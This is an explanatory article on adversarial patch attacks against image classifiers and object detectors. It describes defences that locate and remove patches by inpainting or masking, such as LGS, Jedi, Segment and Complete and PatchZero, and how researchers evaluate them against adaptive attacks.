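# Removing adversarial patches from images by inpainting and generative purification

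## What is an adversarial patch, and what does it mean to purify an image?

An adversarial patch is a pattern that covers one region of an image and makes a computer vision model give a wrong answer. An attacker can add the pattern to the image file, or print it as a sticker and put it in front of a camera. The best-known demonstration is in *Adversarial Patch*, by Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017). They photographed a banana on a table, and the image classifier VGG16 labelled the picture "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put a printed sticker on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, by Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), lists later attacks that use patches, stickers and printed clothing against traffic-sign readers, person detectors and vehicle detectors.

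One defence is a purifier, a step that tries to remove adversarial content from an image before the vision model processes it. The purifiers covered here look for the patch, delete it and fill the hole with either a flat colour or content inferred from the rest of the image. Filling the hole with inferred content is called inpainting.

### The patch as a formula

Let x be a clean image with pixel values between 0 and 1. The attacked image is

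x_adv = (1 − A)·x + A·δ

Here A is a map with a 1 at every pixel the patch covers and a 0 everywhere else, δ is the pattern, and the dot means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula replaces the image x with δ inside the patch and leaves it unchanged elsewhere.

Most research on adversarial images concerns a different attack, which changes every pixel very slightly: x_adv = x + δ, with each value of δ kept within a small limit. Sharma, Bian and colleagues give this formula alongside the one for patches in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks* (2022). A common limit is 8/256, or about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, a change people cannot see. A patch has no such limit, so a black pixel may become white. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018), an early defence paper, describes the older attacks as adding noise to the picture and a patch as replacing part of it.

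Faint noise leaves every pixel within 0.03 of its original value, so a purifier only has to make small corrections. A patch replaces the original content completely, so the purifier has to guess what was there from the surroundings. In an intermediate case, *Localizing Adversarial Attacks To Produces More Imperceptible Noise* (2025) confines the noise to one region but adds it to the existing pixels, so some of the original content survives.

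Some papers give the size of a patch as a share of the image's area, and others give its side length in pixels. Many classifiers take images of 224 by 224 pixels. In an image of that size, a square patch covering 5% of the area measures roughly 50 by 50 pixels, and one covering 15% measures roughly 87 by 87. Tripling the area makes the side only about 1.7 times as long. The share also depends on the size of the image, so a patch of 42 by 42 pixels covers 2% of a 299 by 299 image but 3.5% of a 224 by 224 one.

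The attacker gives up stealth. Brown and colleagues considered this a minor drawback because many systems run without anyone checking each input, and a passer-by who notices the sticker may think it is art.

### Four attacks that recur in the tests

AdvP is the attack from *Adversarial Patch*, in which Brown and colleagues looked for one pattern that works in any scene. At each training step, they pasted the pattern into random photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusted it to raise the average log-probability of the target label. This averaging is a form of expectation over transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make objects that stay adversarial as the camera moves. A classifier labelled their 3D-printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs.

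*LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018) uses a smaller patch, about 2% of the image, and keeps it off the main object. The attacker trains the patch to push the prediction both towards the target label and away from the current one. When Karmon and colleagues trained a patch for a single image and position, moving it by one pixel was enough to restore the correct label. Training over many images and positions removed that weakness. With pixel values in the valid range, these patches made the target label the top prediction in 74.1% of attempts on new images.

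Li and Ji (2021) reasoned that different images have different weak spots, so in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack* (GDPA) they trained a network that takes an image and outputs both the patch's pattern and its position at once. GDPA can also blend the pattern with the image instead of replacing the pixels there, which makes the patch fainter.

RHDE, the attack in *Adversarial Sticker* (Wei, Guo and Yu, 2021), uses ordinary stickers instead of a computed pattern. It searches only for the position and rotation at which a sticker makes a face recogniser fail. This evolutionary search keeps the placements that work best and varies them, using only the model's predicted labels and probabilities.

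Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*, ran all four against two undefended classifiers, the convolutional network Inception-V3 and the transformer Swin-S, using only images that the classifiers already labelled correctly.

| Attack | What the attacker optimises | Accuracy left, Inception-V3 | Accuracy left, Swin-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvP | pattern | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| LaVAN | pattern | 8.2% | 3.5% |
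| GDPA | pattern and position | 64.8% | 78.1% |
| RHDE | position and rotation of a real sticker | 39.8% | 51.6% |

The weak result in the GDPA row is odd because Li and Ji reported that the attack succeeded on 96.3% of ImageNet images with a patch covering just 1% of the area, though in a different set-up. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPAD*, also found the attack weak. It only reduced the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional classifier, from 83.9% to 77.1%. A high score against GDPA on such models is therefore weak evidence that a defence works, because most of the predictions were right without the defence.

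### How a small patch affects the whole prediction

A sticker in the corner of an image can change a model's prediction for an object in the middle, partly because of how the network combines pixels. In a convolutional network, a value in the first layer typically depends on a 3 by 3 block of pixels. A second such layer combines neighbouring values from the first, so each of its values depends on a 5 by 5 block, and after ten layers the block is 21 by 21. This region is called the receptive field, and it grows much faster if layers in between shrink the image. A single value deep in the network may depend on most of the image, so one extreme patch can disturb values computed for places far away from it.

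Transformers mix information sooner because they cut the image into tiles, and each layer updates every tile using the others (in some designs, only those nearby). Fu and colleagues used this to explain why AdvP left the transformer Swin-V2 with 0.5% accuracy and ConvNeXt with 4.7%. The difference is weak evidence, though, because it is small and both accuracies are close to zero.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) points out a further weakness in object detectors, which draw a labelled box around each object. Detectors use an object's surroundings as evidence about it, so a patch in one part of an image can make them miss a real object, or report a nonexistent one, in another part.

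Brown and colleagues' simpler explanation for classifiers is that a classifier must choose one label for a scene with several things in it, so it learns to pick the most salient, and the patch is more salient than any real object. Karmon and colleagues tested this by computing which pixels would have to change to undo a misclassification. If the network had been responding only to the patch, the changes should have fallen mostly inside it. In some images, at least as much change was needed outside the patch as inside, and in others little of the change was inside it. This result casts doubt on any defence that looks for the patch among the pixels to which the classifier responds most strongly.

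### Finding, removing and filling

A purifier of the kind treated here works in a fixed order. Localisation comes first: the purifier estimates which pixels belong to the patch and records them in a mask M, with 1 for "patch" and 0 for "keep". It then deletes the masked pixels and fills the gap with replacement content r. The result is

x_pur = (1 − M)·x_adv + M·r

and the vision model makes its prediction from x_pur. Some defences stop at a plain fill, where r is black or an average colour. Others compute r by inpainting, with classical image processing, a trained network or a diffusion model, which is a generative model that builds images by removing noise.

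If the mask is exactly right (M = A), the formula reduces to (1 − A)·x + A·r. The pattern δ is gone, so the attacker no longer has any direct influence on the image. A defense can fall short of this result in two separate ways.

The mask can miss all or part of the patch. Any patch pixels outside the mask reach the model unchanged, and a leftover strip may be enough to cause the error. Fu and colleagues show an example in which the defence from *Segment and Complete* leaves some adversarial pixels behind. The mask can also cover pixels outside the patch, which removes real content, and this can happen even on images without a patch.

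The fill can also mislead the model even when the mask is correct. A black square is an unusual object, and a classifier may treat it as evidence about the scene. In another example from Fu and colleagues, Jedi, a defence that finds patches by their high entropy, leaves distortions in the repaired area that interfere with recognition. Mask and fill failures need separate fixes, because a better localiser cannot repair a bad fill and realistic inpainting does not help where the mask is empty. An accuracy figure for the whole pipeline does not show which step failed.

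The main attraction of purification is that it leaves the vision model unchanged. The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which engineers train the model on attacked images until it labels them correctly. Liu and colleagues tried this with a detector on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. They made ten passes through the data, each taking about thirty-two hours on ten graphics processors. The detector's score on clean images fell from 49.0 to 40.2, while its score under attack with patches of 100 by 100 pixels rose only from 14.4 to 18.6. They acknowledge that longer training might have given better results, but they did not have the resources for it. Their purifier could be moved from one detector (Faster R-CNN) to another (SSD) without retraining. On clean images, SSD scored 44.5 without the purifier and 44.4 with it. Under attack, SSD with the purifier scored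 38.8.

### How researchers score a defence

For classifiers, two numbers matter most. Clean accuracy is the share of patch-free images labelled correctly with the defence on, so it measures the damage a purifier does when there is nothing to remove. Robust accuracy is the same share for attacked images. A purifier that blanks out half of every picture might remove every patch and still be useless, and only its clean accuracy would show this.

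How to interpret these percentages depends on the classifier's accuracy on clean images without a defense. Kang and colleagues measured robust accuracy on 512 images that the classifier already labelled correctly, so this baseline is 100% by construction. In Fu and colleagues' main ImageNet tests, the baseline for ConvNeXt is 83.9%. A robust accuracy of 82% would therefore be 18 points below the baseline in the first setting but only 1.9 points below it in the second.

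Papers on attacks usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Any wrong label counts in an untargeted attack, but a targeted attack must produce the chosen label, so the same patch can have two quite different success rates. Detectors need a more detailed rule, and Liu and colleagues count a success when the detector draws a box that overlaps the patch, with confidence above 0.30 and the label the attacker wanted. By that rule, the photographed patches in their physical test succeeded only 7.97% of the time against the undefended detector, so a defence could show little improvement.

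Detectors are generally scored by mean average precision (mAP), and the detector scores above are mAP figures in per cent. A predicted box counts as correct if its label is right and it overlaps the true box enough. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and Liu and colleagues require it to be at least 0.5. The evaluator then goes through the predicted boxes from the highest confidence score to the lowest, tracking precision, the share of boxes so far that are correct, and recall, the share of true objects found so far. Average precision summarises the resulting curve for one type of object, and mAP is the mean over all types. Missed objects and invented ones both lower mAP, so it suits patch attacks, which cause both.

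### Attackers who know about the defence

All of these scores depend on what the attacker knows. If the attacker optimises the patch against the vision model alone, the patch isn't designed to survive purification. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows the defence and optimises the patch against the purifier and the model together. Attackers normally do this with gradients. They compute how a small change in each patch pixel would change the final prediction, then adjust all of the pixels in the most harmful direction.

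Many purifiers contain a step at which this calculation breaks down. Suppose the purifier gives each pixel a score s for how patch-like it is and masks the pixel when s is above 0.5. One patch pixel has a score of 0.70. The attacker alters the pattern slightly and the score drops to 0.69, but the purifier still masks the pixel and the prediction stays the same. Write m for the mask value (0 or 1) and L for the error the attacker wants to increase. By the chain rule, the gradient that reaches the pattern through the mask is

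dL/dδ = (dL/dm) · (dm/ds) · (ds/dδ)

The middle factor is zero everywhere except at exactly 0.5, where it is undefined. The whole product is therefore zero, so the attacker cannot tell from the gradient that a score of 0.49 would restore the pixel. A gradient-based attack will stall, and the defence will look strong even if it is easy to bypass.

To get a usable gradient, the attacker keeps the real threshold when running the defence forwards but treats dm/ds as 1 when computing gradients. The gradient then points towards patterns with lower scores, and after enough steps some pixels fall below the threshold. This substitution is called the straight-through estimator and comes from work on training networks with on-off units. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) traces it to a lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and notes that the resulting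 gradient is biased, though it has the right sign for a single layer.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, generalized the trick into a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). When a step has no useful gradient, the attacker keeps the step in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that gives similar outputs. Using the smooth function in both passes worked far less well, or not at all. If a purifier's output is close to its input, the simplest replacement is the identity function, which means ignoring the purifier when computing gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine published defences without mathematical guarantees. Seven relied on broken gradients, and the new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

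The identity approximation is popular against diffusion models because, as *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) explains, exact gradients through them take a lot of time and memory. It is a doubtful choice for patches, because a purifier that repaints a patch changes exactly the pixels the attacker controls, so its output there is nothing like its input. The identity also gives no information about how to keep the patch from being masked, which is the attacker's best strategy. Fu and colleagues attacked their defence with this kind of BPDA, whereas Kang and colleagues added a straight-through estimator for the thresholding step, so the robust accuracy that both papers report "under BPDA" comes from different attacks.

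The attacker's remaining obstacle is that a diffusion model adds fresh noise on every run, so a gradient from one run may point the wrong way for the next. The attacker can again use EOT, the averaging used to train AdvP, by running the defence several times on the same image and averaging the gradients. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, but each step takes several times as much computation.

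None of these tools makes an attack adaptive by itself. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences, most of whose designers had already tried adaptive tests. They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own attack. In a small example of this, Liu and colleagues built a more elaborate smooth approximation of one thresholding step in their purifier, expecting a stronger attack, but the plain straight-through estimator produced a stronger one.

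## How do defences smooth or inpaint a patch with classical image processing?

The earliest purifiers for patches used techniques from photo restoration. They find the patch by a simple statistical sign, such as sharp contrast, then darken it or fill it with surrounding colours. Most of their reported results, including the figures below, come from tests against attackers who did not know about the defence.

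### Filling a hole from its edges

Classical inpainting needs no training data because it works only from the remaining pixels of the same image. *Image inpainting*, an early paper on the technique, lists its intended uses as restoring old photographs and damaged film, and removing subtitles, microphones or wires. The user marks the area to fill, and the program extends the lines of equal brightness that reach its border into the area.

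The simplest approach uses the diffusion equation, which also describes how heat spreads. (Diffusion models are named after the same physics but work differently.) The program sets each missing pixel to the average of its neighbours and repeats this until the values stop changing. Suppose a row of pixels has three missing values, with 0.2 on the left of the gap and 0.8 on the right. The missing pixels settle at 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65. That is a good guess if the gap hid evening sky, but if it hid the sharp edge of a roof, the repair blurs the edge.

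Telea's fast-marching method, from 2004, fills the hole in one pass. It starts with the missing pixels at the border, treats them as known once it has filled them, and moves inward. Hayes (2018), in *On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking*, gives the formula for a missing pixel u with known pixels v nearby:

I(u) = Σ w(u,v)·[I(v) + ∇I(v)·(u − v)] / Σ w(u,v)

Here I(v) is the brightness at v, ∇I(v) is the slope of the brightness there, and w(u,v) is a weight. The program predicts the brightness at u by extending the slope from each known pixel, then takes the weighted average of the predictions. If brightness has been rising by 0.1 per pixel and the last known value is 0.6, the prediction from that pixel for the next one is 0.7. Hayes chose this method because it is fast, and accepted that others give more accurate repairs.

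Coherence transport, which Bornemann and März introduced in 2007, also works inward from the border, but first estimates which way the nearby edges run. März's *A well-posedness framework for inpainting based on coherence transport* describes it as carrying image information into the hole along these directions. A straight kerb can therefore continue across a gap without blurring.

None of these methods can rebuild an object. If a patch hides a dog's head, the pixels around the hole show only fur and grass, and the program fills the hole with a mixture of the two.

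Hayes measured how much this matters by giving the program the exact location of each patch. He used 400 ImageNet photographs and counted how many successful attacks the repair undid. With the classifier VGG-19 and untargeted LaVAN patches, Telea's method restored the correct label in 99.0% of cases when the patch covered 2% of the image, 88.0% at 10%, and 68.5% at 25%. For AdvP patches covering 25% of the image, the rate ranged from 44.2% to 70.9%, depending on the classifier, the target label and the strength of the attack. Because the mask was exact, the failures come from the hidden content and the imperfect fill. Hayes does not explain why the repair worked less well against AdvP than against LaVAN, but the patches' positions are a likelier cause than their patterns, because the repair had already deleted the patterns.

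### Finding the patch from the classifier's response

A real defence has to find the patch by itself. Hayes's method has become known as Digital Watermarking because he treats the patch like a watermark on the image. It finds the patch with a saliency map, which scores each pixel by how strongly it influences the classifier's chosen label. Hayes assumed that the influential pixels in a patch form one dense cluster, whereas those in an ordinary photograph are more scattered.

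In its practical form, Digital Watermarking first computes the saliency map by working backwards from the label's score to the pixels, discarding negative contributions on the way. It keeps the pixels above a threshold, then removes small holes using erosion, which strips a thin layer from the edge of a region, and dilation, which adds one. It discards any region smaller than a set area and turns the remaining regions black instead of inpainting them. Hayes used Telea's inpainting method only when the program was given the patch's location.

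On VGG-19, this version undid 98.0% of targeted LaVAN attacks and 95.9% of AdvP attacks when patches covered 2% of the image. When patches covered 25%, it undid 15.3% and 9.0%. With the location supplied by Hayes and the patch filled using Telea's method, the defence undid 68.5% and 66.2% of the same 25% attacks, so the image content hidden by the patch explains only part of the drop.

Weak attacks were harder to stop than strong ones. An untargeted LaVAN attack ends as soon as the label changes, so its patch influences the classifier only slightly and produces a faint cluster in the saliency map. The defence undid only 63.0% of these attacks at a patch size of 2%.

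The saliency cue has a more basic problem on clean images, where the most influential pixels often belong to the object itself. The defence may then black out what the classifier is supposed to recognise. Hayes found that clean accuracy on VGG-19 fell from 74.2% to 65.4%. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli repeated the test with Inception-V3 on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and accuracy fell from 75.6% to 52.8%. Accuracy was higher, at 67.7%, when the images carried a small LaVAN patch, probably because the patch drew the mask away from the object.

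### Darkening or repainting areas of sharp contrast

Naseer, Khan and Porikli's own defence, Local Gradients Smoothing (LGS), makes no use of the classifier. It relies on the fact that LaVAN and AdvP patches look like dense, colourful noise, with large jumps in value from one pixel to the next. LGS measures the jump at each pixel as

|∇x| = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²)

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions. It rescales the result so that the smallest value in the image is 0 and the largest is 1, and this rescaled map is g. Next it divides g into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets g to zero in every block whose mean is 0.1 or less. Without this step the method would dim every outline in the picture and lower clean accuracy. The output is

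T(x) = x·(1 − λ·g)

with λ·g limited to the range from 0 to 1. When λ is 2.3, a pixel with g = 0.2 keeps 54% of its brightness, and a pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. "Smoothing" is a slightly misleading name for this, since LGS doesn't average any pixels, and a flat area inside the patch keeps its colour. Because the darkening varies from pixel to pixel, LGS doesn't need an exact outline of the patch. It still makes a yes-or-no decision about each block.

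Naseer and colleagues compared LGS with other ways of cleaning an image. The table gives some of their results for Inception-V3 on ImageNet, with LaVAN patches of 42 by 42 and 60 by 60 pixels.

| Defence | Accuracy, no patch | Accuracy, 2% patch | Accuracy, 4% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 11.0% | 0.8% |
| LGS, λ = 2.3 | 71.1% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| LGS, λ = 1.5 | 72.7% | 67.7% | 55.7% |
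| Digital Watermarking | 52.8% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| Median filter | 70.6% | 63.9% | 59.8% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 70.0% | 45.0% | 22.0% |

A higher λ lowers clean accuracy slightly but raises accuracy under attack by much more, especially with the larger patch. JPEG compression, which engineers had proposed as a defence against faint noise, removes fine detail from the whole image but leaves much of a patch's strong contrast. The median filter, which replaces each pixel with the median of its 3 by 3 neighbourhood, works surprisingly well for such a simple tool.

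These tests were easier for LGS because Naseer and colleagues placed the LaVAN patches near the image borders, where they were unlikely to cover the main object, so the dark smudge left in their place did little to hurt classification. In a separate test, they used 1,000 images that the classifier labelled "toaster" with at least 90% confidence because of an AdvP patch covering 10% of the area. Accuracy rose from zero to 90.5% with LGS and to 80% with Digital Watermarking. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2023) recounts how attackers who took the defences into account later broke both.

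Anand and colleagues adapted the idea to video in 2020 with Inpainting with Laplacian Prior (ILP). They wanted to protect systems that use optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between one frame and the next, to recognise human actions. ILP paints over the patch rather than leaving a black smudge, because the flow network would have to estimate the smudge's motion too.

Scheurer and colleagues give formulas for the steps of ILP, which uses second derivatives to measure how quickly the slope of the brightness changes. Across pixels with values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the slope is constant and the second derivative is zero. Across 0, 1 and 0, it is −2. The second derivative is therefore zero for steady shading and large in magnitude for pixel-level noise. ILP splits the image into overlapping blocks and marks a pixel as suspect if any block containing it exceeds a threshold. One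 noisy corner can put a whole block over the threshold, so ILP then checks each suspect pixel separately and unmarks those whose own second derivative is low. It fills in the remaining suspect pixels with Telea's method.

Frames repaired by ILP look better than those from LGS, but they still harm the flow estimate. Scheurer and colleagues ran both defences on clean frames from KITTI, a collection of driving footage. The average error of GMA, an accurate flow method, rose from 0.61 pixels to 1.39 with ILP and to 1.55 with LGS. Even patches designed without accounting for the defence generally disturbed the flow more with ILP or LGS than with no defence. FlowNetC, an older network, was the only exception among the seven methods tested. Scheurer and colleagues attribute the harm to the loss of image detail far from any patch. Losing some texture matters less for a classifier, which gives one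 label to the whole image, than for a flow method, which has to match texture at every pixel.

### Finding the patch by its entropy

Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, looked for patches by their Shannon entropy, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a small window are. If p_i is the share of the window's pixels with brightness i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i·log₂(p_i)

A blank window scores 0. A window that is half black and half white scores 1, and one in which all 256 brightness levels are equally common scores 8, the maximum.

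In crops of 50 by 50 pixels, the mean entropy of adversarial patches was about 30% or more above that of natural images, although the two ranges overlapped slightly. Tarchoun and colleagues also followed one patch through its training, where it began as a uniform colour and its entropy soon climbed past the natural average to nearly the level of random noise. They suspect that a patch needs high entropy because it has to pack a lot of information into a small area, but acknowledge that nobody has proved this.

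Jedi slides a window across the image, computes the entropy at each position and keeps the areas above

threshold = μ + (w_tolerance + w_image)·σ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entropy in clean images from the same application. The first weight sets how cautious the defence should be. The second depends on the image at hand, because a limit that works in an office may not work outdoors.

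The remaining regions are usually fragments, some inside the patch and some on edges elsewhere in the scene. Jedi deletes scattered fragments and passes the others to an autoencoder, a small network that completes partial shapes. The autoencoder has a single hidden layer of 100 units, and Tarchoun and colleagues trained it on masks with the likely positions, sizes and shapes of patches. *SpaNN* (2025), a later paper, writes Jedi out as an algorithm and applies a second threshold to the autoencoder's output. It also uses Jedi to detect attacks, flagging an image if the repair changes the classifier's label.

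Jedi fills in the patch using coherence transport. Tarchoun and colleagues argue that the repair doesn't have to match the original scene, because a modern network can usually produce the right output if the new pixels resemble their surroundings. They tested the whole pipeline on two classification datasets, using accuracy as the metric, and two person-detection datasets, using average precision.

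| Images | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, with Jedi |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classification) | 74.1% | 39.3% | 64.3% |
| Pascal VOC 07 (classification) | 72.2% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| CASIA (detection, indoors) | 91.5% | 39.6% | 88.2% |
| INRIA (detection, outdoors) | 53.2% | 12.2% | 28.0% |

The paper's main claim is that Jedi detects 90% of patches on average. A patch counts as detected if the area it shares with the mask is more than half of the total area the two cover. A mask could miss 45% of the patch and still pass if it lay entirely inside the patch, though most of Jedi's masks on the classification sets were much better than that. The detection rate was 87.2% for LaVAN on ImageNet, 90.7% for AdvP on Pascal VOC and 93.5% for a patch that hides people from the detector YOLO on CASIA. For natural-looking patches on INRIA it was only 38.8%. The first three rates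 average 90.5% and all four average 77.6%, so the 90% figure appears to leave out INRIA. By the same measure, LGS detected between 34.3% and 57.3% of the patches in the first three tests but 73.1% of those on INRIA.

Tarchoun and colleagues also report that Jedi restores "up to 94%" of the outputs spoiled by successful attacks. This is the best result in the set; on ImageNet the share was 67.0%. On INRIA, Jedi recovered only 15.9 of the 41.1 points of average precision that the attack had removed.

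Jedi's effect on images without a patch is harder to judge, because the "clean accuracy" in the paper's main tables is that of the undefended model. The closest substitute is the share of correct predictions that Jedi made wrong on images whose patch had failed to fool the classifier, which was 2.8% on ImageNet.

### Ordinary scenes that resemble a patch

Printed text, wire mesh and foliage can all set off these defences, but the edge and entropy cues respond to them differently. Black letters on white paper have the sharpest possible jumps in brightness, so LGS and ILP are likely to darken or repaint small, dense print. This could be a serious fault in a system that reads signs. The same print has low entropy because it contains few brightness levels. Equal stripes of pure black and white, for example, have an entropy of 1 bit out of a possible 8. A wire fence in front of a plain wall also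 combines sharp edges with low entropy. Foliage has many edges and many shades, so it can trigger both cues.

Some content has high entropy but almost no contrast between neighbouring pixels. For example, a window 50 pixels wide in which each column is one shade brighter than the last has an entropy of log₂(50), or about 5.6, yet LGS would detect almost nothing there. Large smooth areas like this could in principle cause problems for Jedi, although Tarchoun and colleagues found that high entropy in natural images occurs mostly at edges. They name city streets and forests as the backgrounds with the highest entropy. Such scenery could help explain Jedi's poor score on the outdoor INRIA photographs, but it may not be the only reason, because the detector was also much weaker on those photographs before any attack.

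*Saliuitl* (2025) criticises defences of this type for relying on a fixed threshold for a single feature, such as entropy. The criticism does not fully apply to Jedi, whose threshold varies with the image. But even an adjustable threshold still relies on a single feature, so if it is high enough to leave a tree unaltered, it also misses any patch with no more entropy than the leaves.

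## How do trained networks find a patch and blank it out?

LGS and Jedi each look for a hand-picked cue. Around 2021, researchers began training networks on examples to recognise patches instead. Examples are easy to make, because whoever pastes a patch into an image knows which pixels it covers. The network only has to predict the mask, and the defence then replaces the masked pixels with a plain fill.

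### Learning the mask from examples

*Segment and Complete* (SAC) predicts the mask with a U-Net. This network shrinks the image in stages to take in more of the surroundings, then enlarges the result to full size, adding back fine detail from the earlier stages. It outputs the probability that each pixel belongs to a patch, and SAC marks pixels with a probability above 0.5 as part of a patch.

Liu and colleagues first attacked a Faster R-CNN detector to produce 55,000 images containing square patches 100 pixels wide. They trained the U-Net on 50,000 of these and kept the rest for checking. The loss is −log(p) for each pixel inside the patch and −log(1 − p) for each pixel outside it, where p is the network's estimate of the probability that the pixel belongs to a patch. A patch pixel adds about 0.1 to the loss if p is 0.9, and about 2.3 if p is 0.1. In 30% of cases they replaced the attacked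 image with its clean original, so that the network also learned to leave clean images unchanged.

The U-Net is itself a neural network, though, so an attacker can design a patch that it overlooks. Liu and colleagues therefore added a second round, which they call self adversarial training. At each step, the training program builds a new patch that makes the U-Net's own loss as large as possible, then trains the U-Net to find that patch anyway. The quantity to minimise is

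λ·L(clean image) + (1 − λ)·L(image with the new patch)

with λ = 0.3, so patched images count for more than clean ones. The program knows where it put each patch, so this round needs no labels for the objects in the picture and never runs the object detector. It still took about eight hours on ten graphics processors for COCO.

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) trains its network against attacks on the whole pipeline. The network is a PSPNet, which summarises the image over regions of several sizes before it classifies each pixel. It has over 25 million parameters, compared with about one million in SAC's U-Net. In the first stage of training, the patches target only the classifier or detector that PatchZero protects, and half of the training images are clean. Once the PSPNet starts to find these patches reliably, training switches to patches that target the PSPNet and the protected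 model together. The attack uses BPDA to approximate gradients through the 0.5 threshold, replacing the threshold with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve.

The order matters because an untrained PSPNet produces nearly random gradients, which would misdirect the attack and waste the training. In stage two, the program makes new patches at every step, so the patches and the network keep changing in response to each other. Xu and colleagues note that nothing guaranteed this process would stabilize, but it did in their experiments. The drawback is that the PSPNet depends on the model it protects, and they trained a different one for each task.

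Chiang, Chan and Wu also proposed a trained masking network, MaskNet, to protect existing object detectors in *Adversarial Pixel Masking* (2021), the same year as SAC.

### Covering the pixels the network missed

A network rarely finds every pixel of a patch. PatchZero mostly misses pixels at the patch border, so it widens the mask by a few pixels using dilation. It then fills the mask with the dataset's mean colour, which is zero after the usual input rescaling, hence the defence's name.

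The PSPNet's masks need little correction by dilation. On RESISC-45, a collection of aerial photographs, the network found 99.8% of the patch pixels, and 99.1% of the pixels it marked belonged to a patch. On clean images it wrongly marked about five pixels in a million, or one pixel for every three 256-by-256-pixel images.

SAC corrects larger errors by assuming that the patch is a square. Its method, shape completion, uses the Hamming distance d_H between two masks, which is the number of pixels at which they differ. This counts both the patch pixels that the network missed and the background pixels that it marked by mistake. If the patch has a known side of s pixels, the program tests every s by s window W in the image and accepts it if

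d_H(M_pred, W) / s² ≤ γ

where M_pred is the mask from the U-Net and γ is a tolerance. The final mask is the union of all accepted windows.

If M_pred differs from the true mask by no more than γ·s² pixels, the final mask is guaranteed to cover the entire patch. The true patch is one of the windows, and under this condition it passes the test, so the union contains it. No smaller mask has this guarantee, because any accepted window might be the true patch.

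Take a 4 by 4 image in which the patch fills the central 2 by 2 square and the U-Net has missed its bottom-right pixel. The predicted mask is

```
0 0 0 0
0 1 1 0
0 1 0 0
0 0 0 0
```

If a window contains k marked pixels, the distance is s² plus the total number of marked pixels minus 2k. Here that is 4 + 3 − 2k, or 7 − 2k. The image has nine possible windows.

| Window | Marked pixels inside, k | Distance | Distance ÷ 4 | Accepted at γ = 0.25? |
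|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true patch | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | yes |
| One pixel up, or one pixel left | 2 | 3 | 0.75 | no |
| One pixel down, one pixel right, or diagonally up-left, up-right or down-left | 1 | 5 | 1.25 | no |
| Diagonally down-right | 0 | 7 | 1.75 | no |

Only the true window passes, so the final mask is exactly the patch, including the pixel that the U-Net missed. With a tolerance of 0.75, the windows one pixel up and one pixel left would also pass, and the mask would grow from four pixels to eight. Setting the tolerance too high therefore blanks out real content, while setting it too low leaves the mask empty.

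The same formula keeps the method fast. The program stores running totals of the predicted mask, so it can count the marked pixels in any window from four of them. The running time therefore grows only in proportion to the number of pixels in the image.

A real defender doesn't know the patch's size or the right tolerance. On COCO, Liu and colleagues try sides of 25, 50, 75, 100 and 125 pixels and merge the results. The tolerance starts at 0.1 and rises to 0.37, then 0.56 and so on, for up to fifteen values. The search stops as soon as any window passes. In the 4 by 4 example, nothing passes at 0.1 and the true patch passes at 0.37. An empty predicted mask never produces a false alarm, because its distance from any window, divided by s², is exactly 1, and every tolerance is below 1.

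This search weakens the guarantee, which holds only for the tolerance at which the search stopped. If a window in the wrong place passes at 0.1 and the real patch would pass only at 0.3, the search stops before it finds the patch. The patch's true side length must also be one of the sizes on the list. For patches that may not be square, SAC adds the raw U-Net mask to the completed one, which helps in practice but has no guarantee.

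### Results against attackers who ignore the defence

Liu and colleagues report that SAC raised mAP from 14.4% to 45.0% on 1,000 COCO images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, when the attack targeted only the detector. Clean mAP stayed at 49.0%. In the same test, LGS scored 35.2% and lowered clean mAP to 42.7%. Under an adaptive attack, SAC scored 44.0%. Self adversarial training accounts for most of that score, since the U-Net without that training or shape completion reached only 18.7%. On xView, a set of overhead images, SAC raised mAP from 5.3% to 23.2% for patches of the same size, again with no loss on clean images.

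The test with printed patches is less informative. APRICOT contains 1,011 photographs of sixty printed patches. Liu and colleagues had annotators outline every patch, trained a larger U-Net on photographs of 54 of the patches, and tested it on the 138 photographs of the other six. The attack success rate fell from 7.97% to 2.17%, or from eleven photographs to three. The training photographs also came from the same collection, so the test shows that the U-Net can recognise new patches of a familiar kind, photographed in similar conditions.

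PatchZero's main tests use masked projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that changes only the pixels inside the patch. The patches in the table below were placed at random positions and generated without accounting for PatchZero.

| Task | Patch size | Clean, no defence | Clean, PatchZero | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, PatchZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification, accuracy | 2% of the area | 81.62% | 81.47% | 14.35% | 75.60% |
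| RESISC-45 classification, accuracy | 9% of the area | 92.9% | 92.9% | 3.0% | 87.5% |
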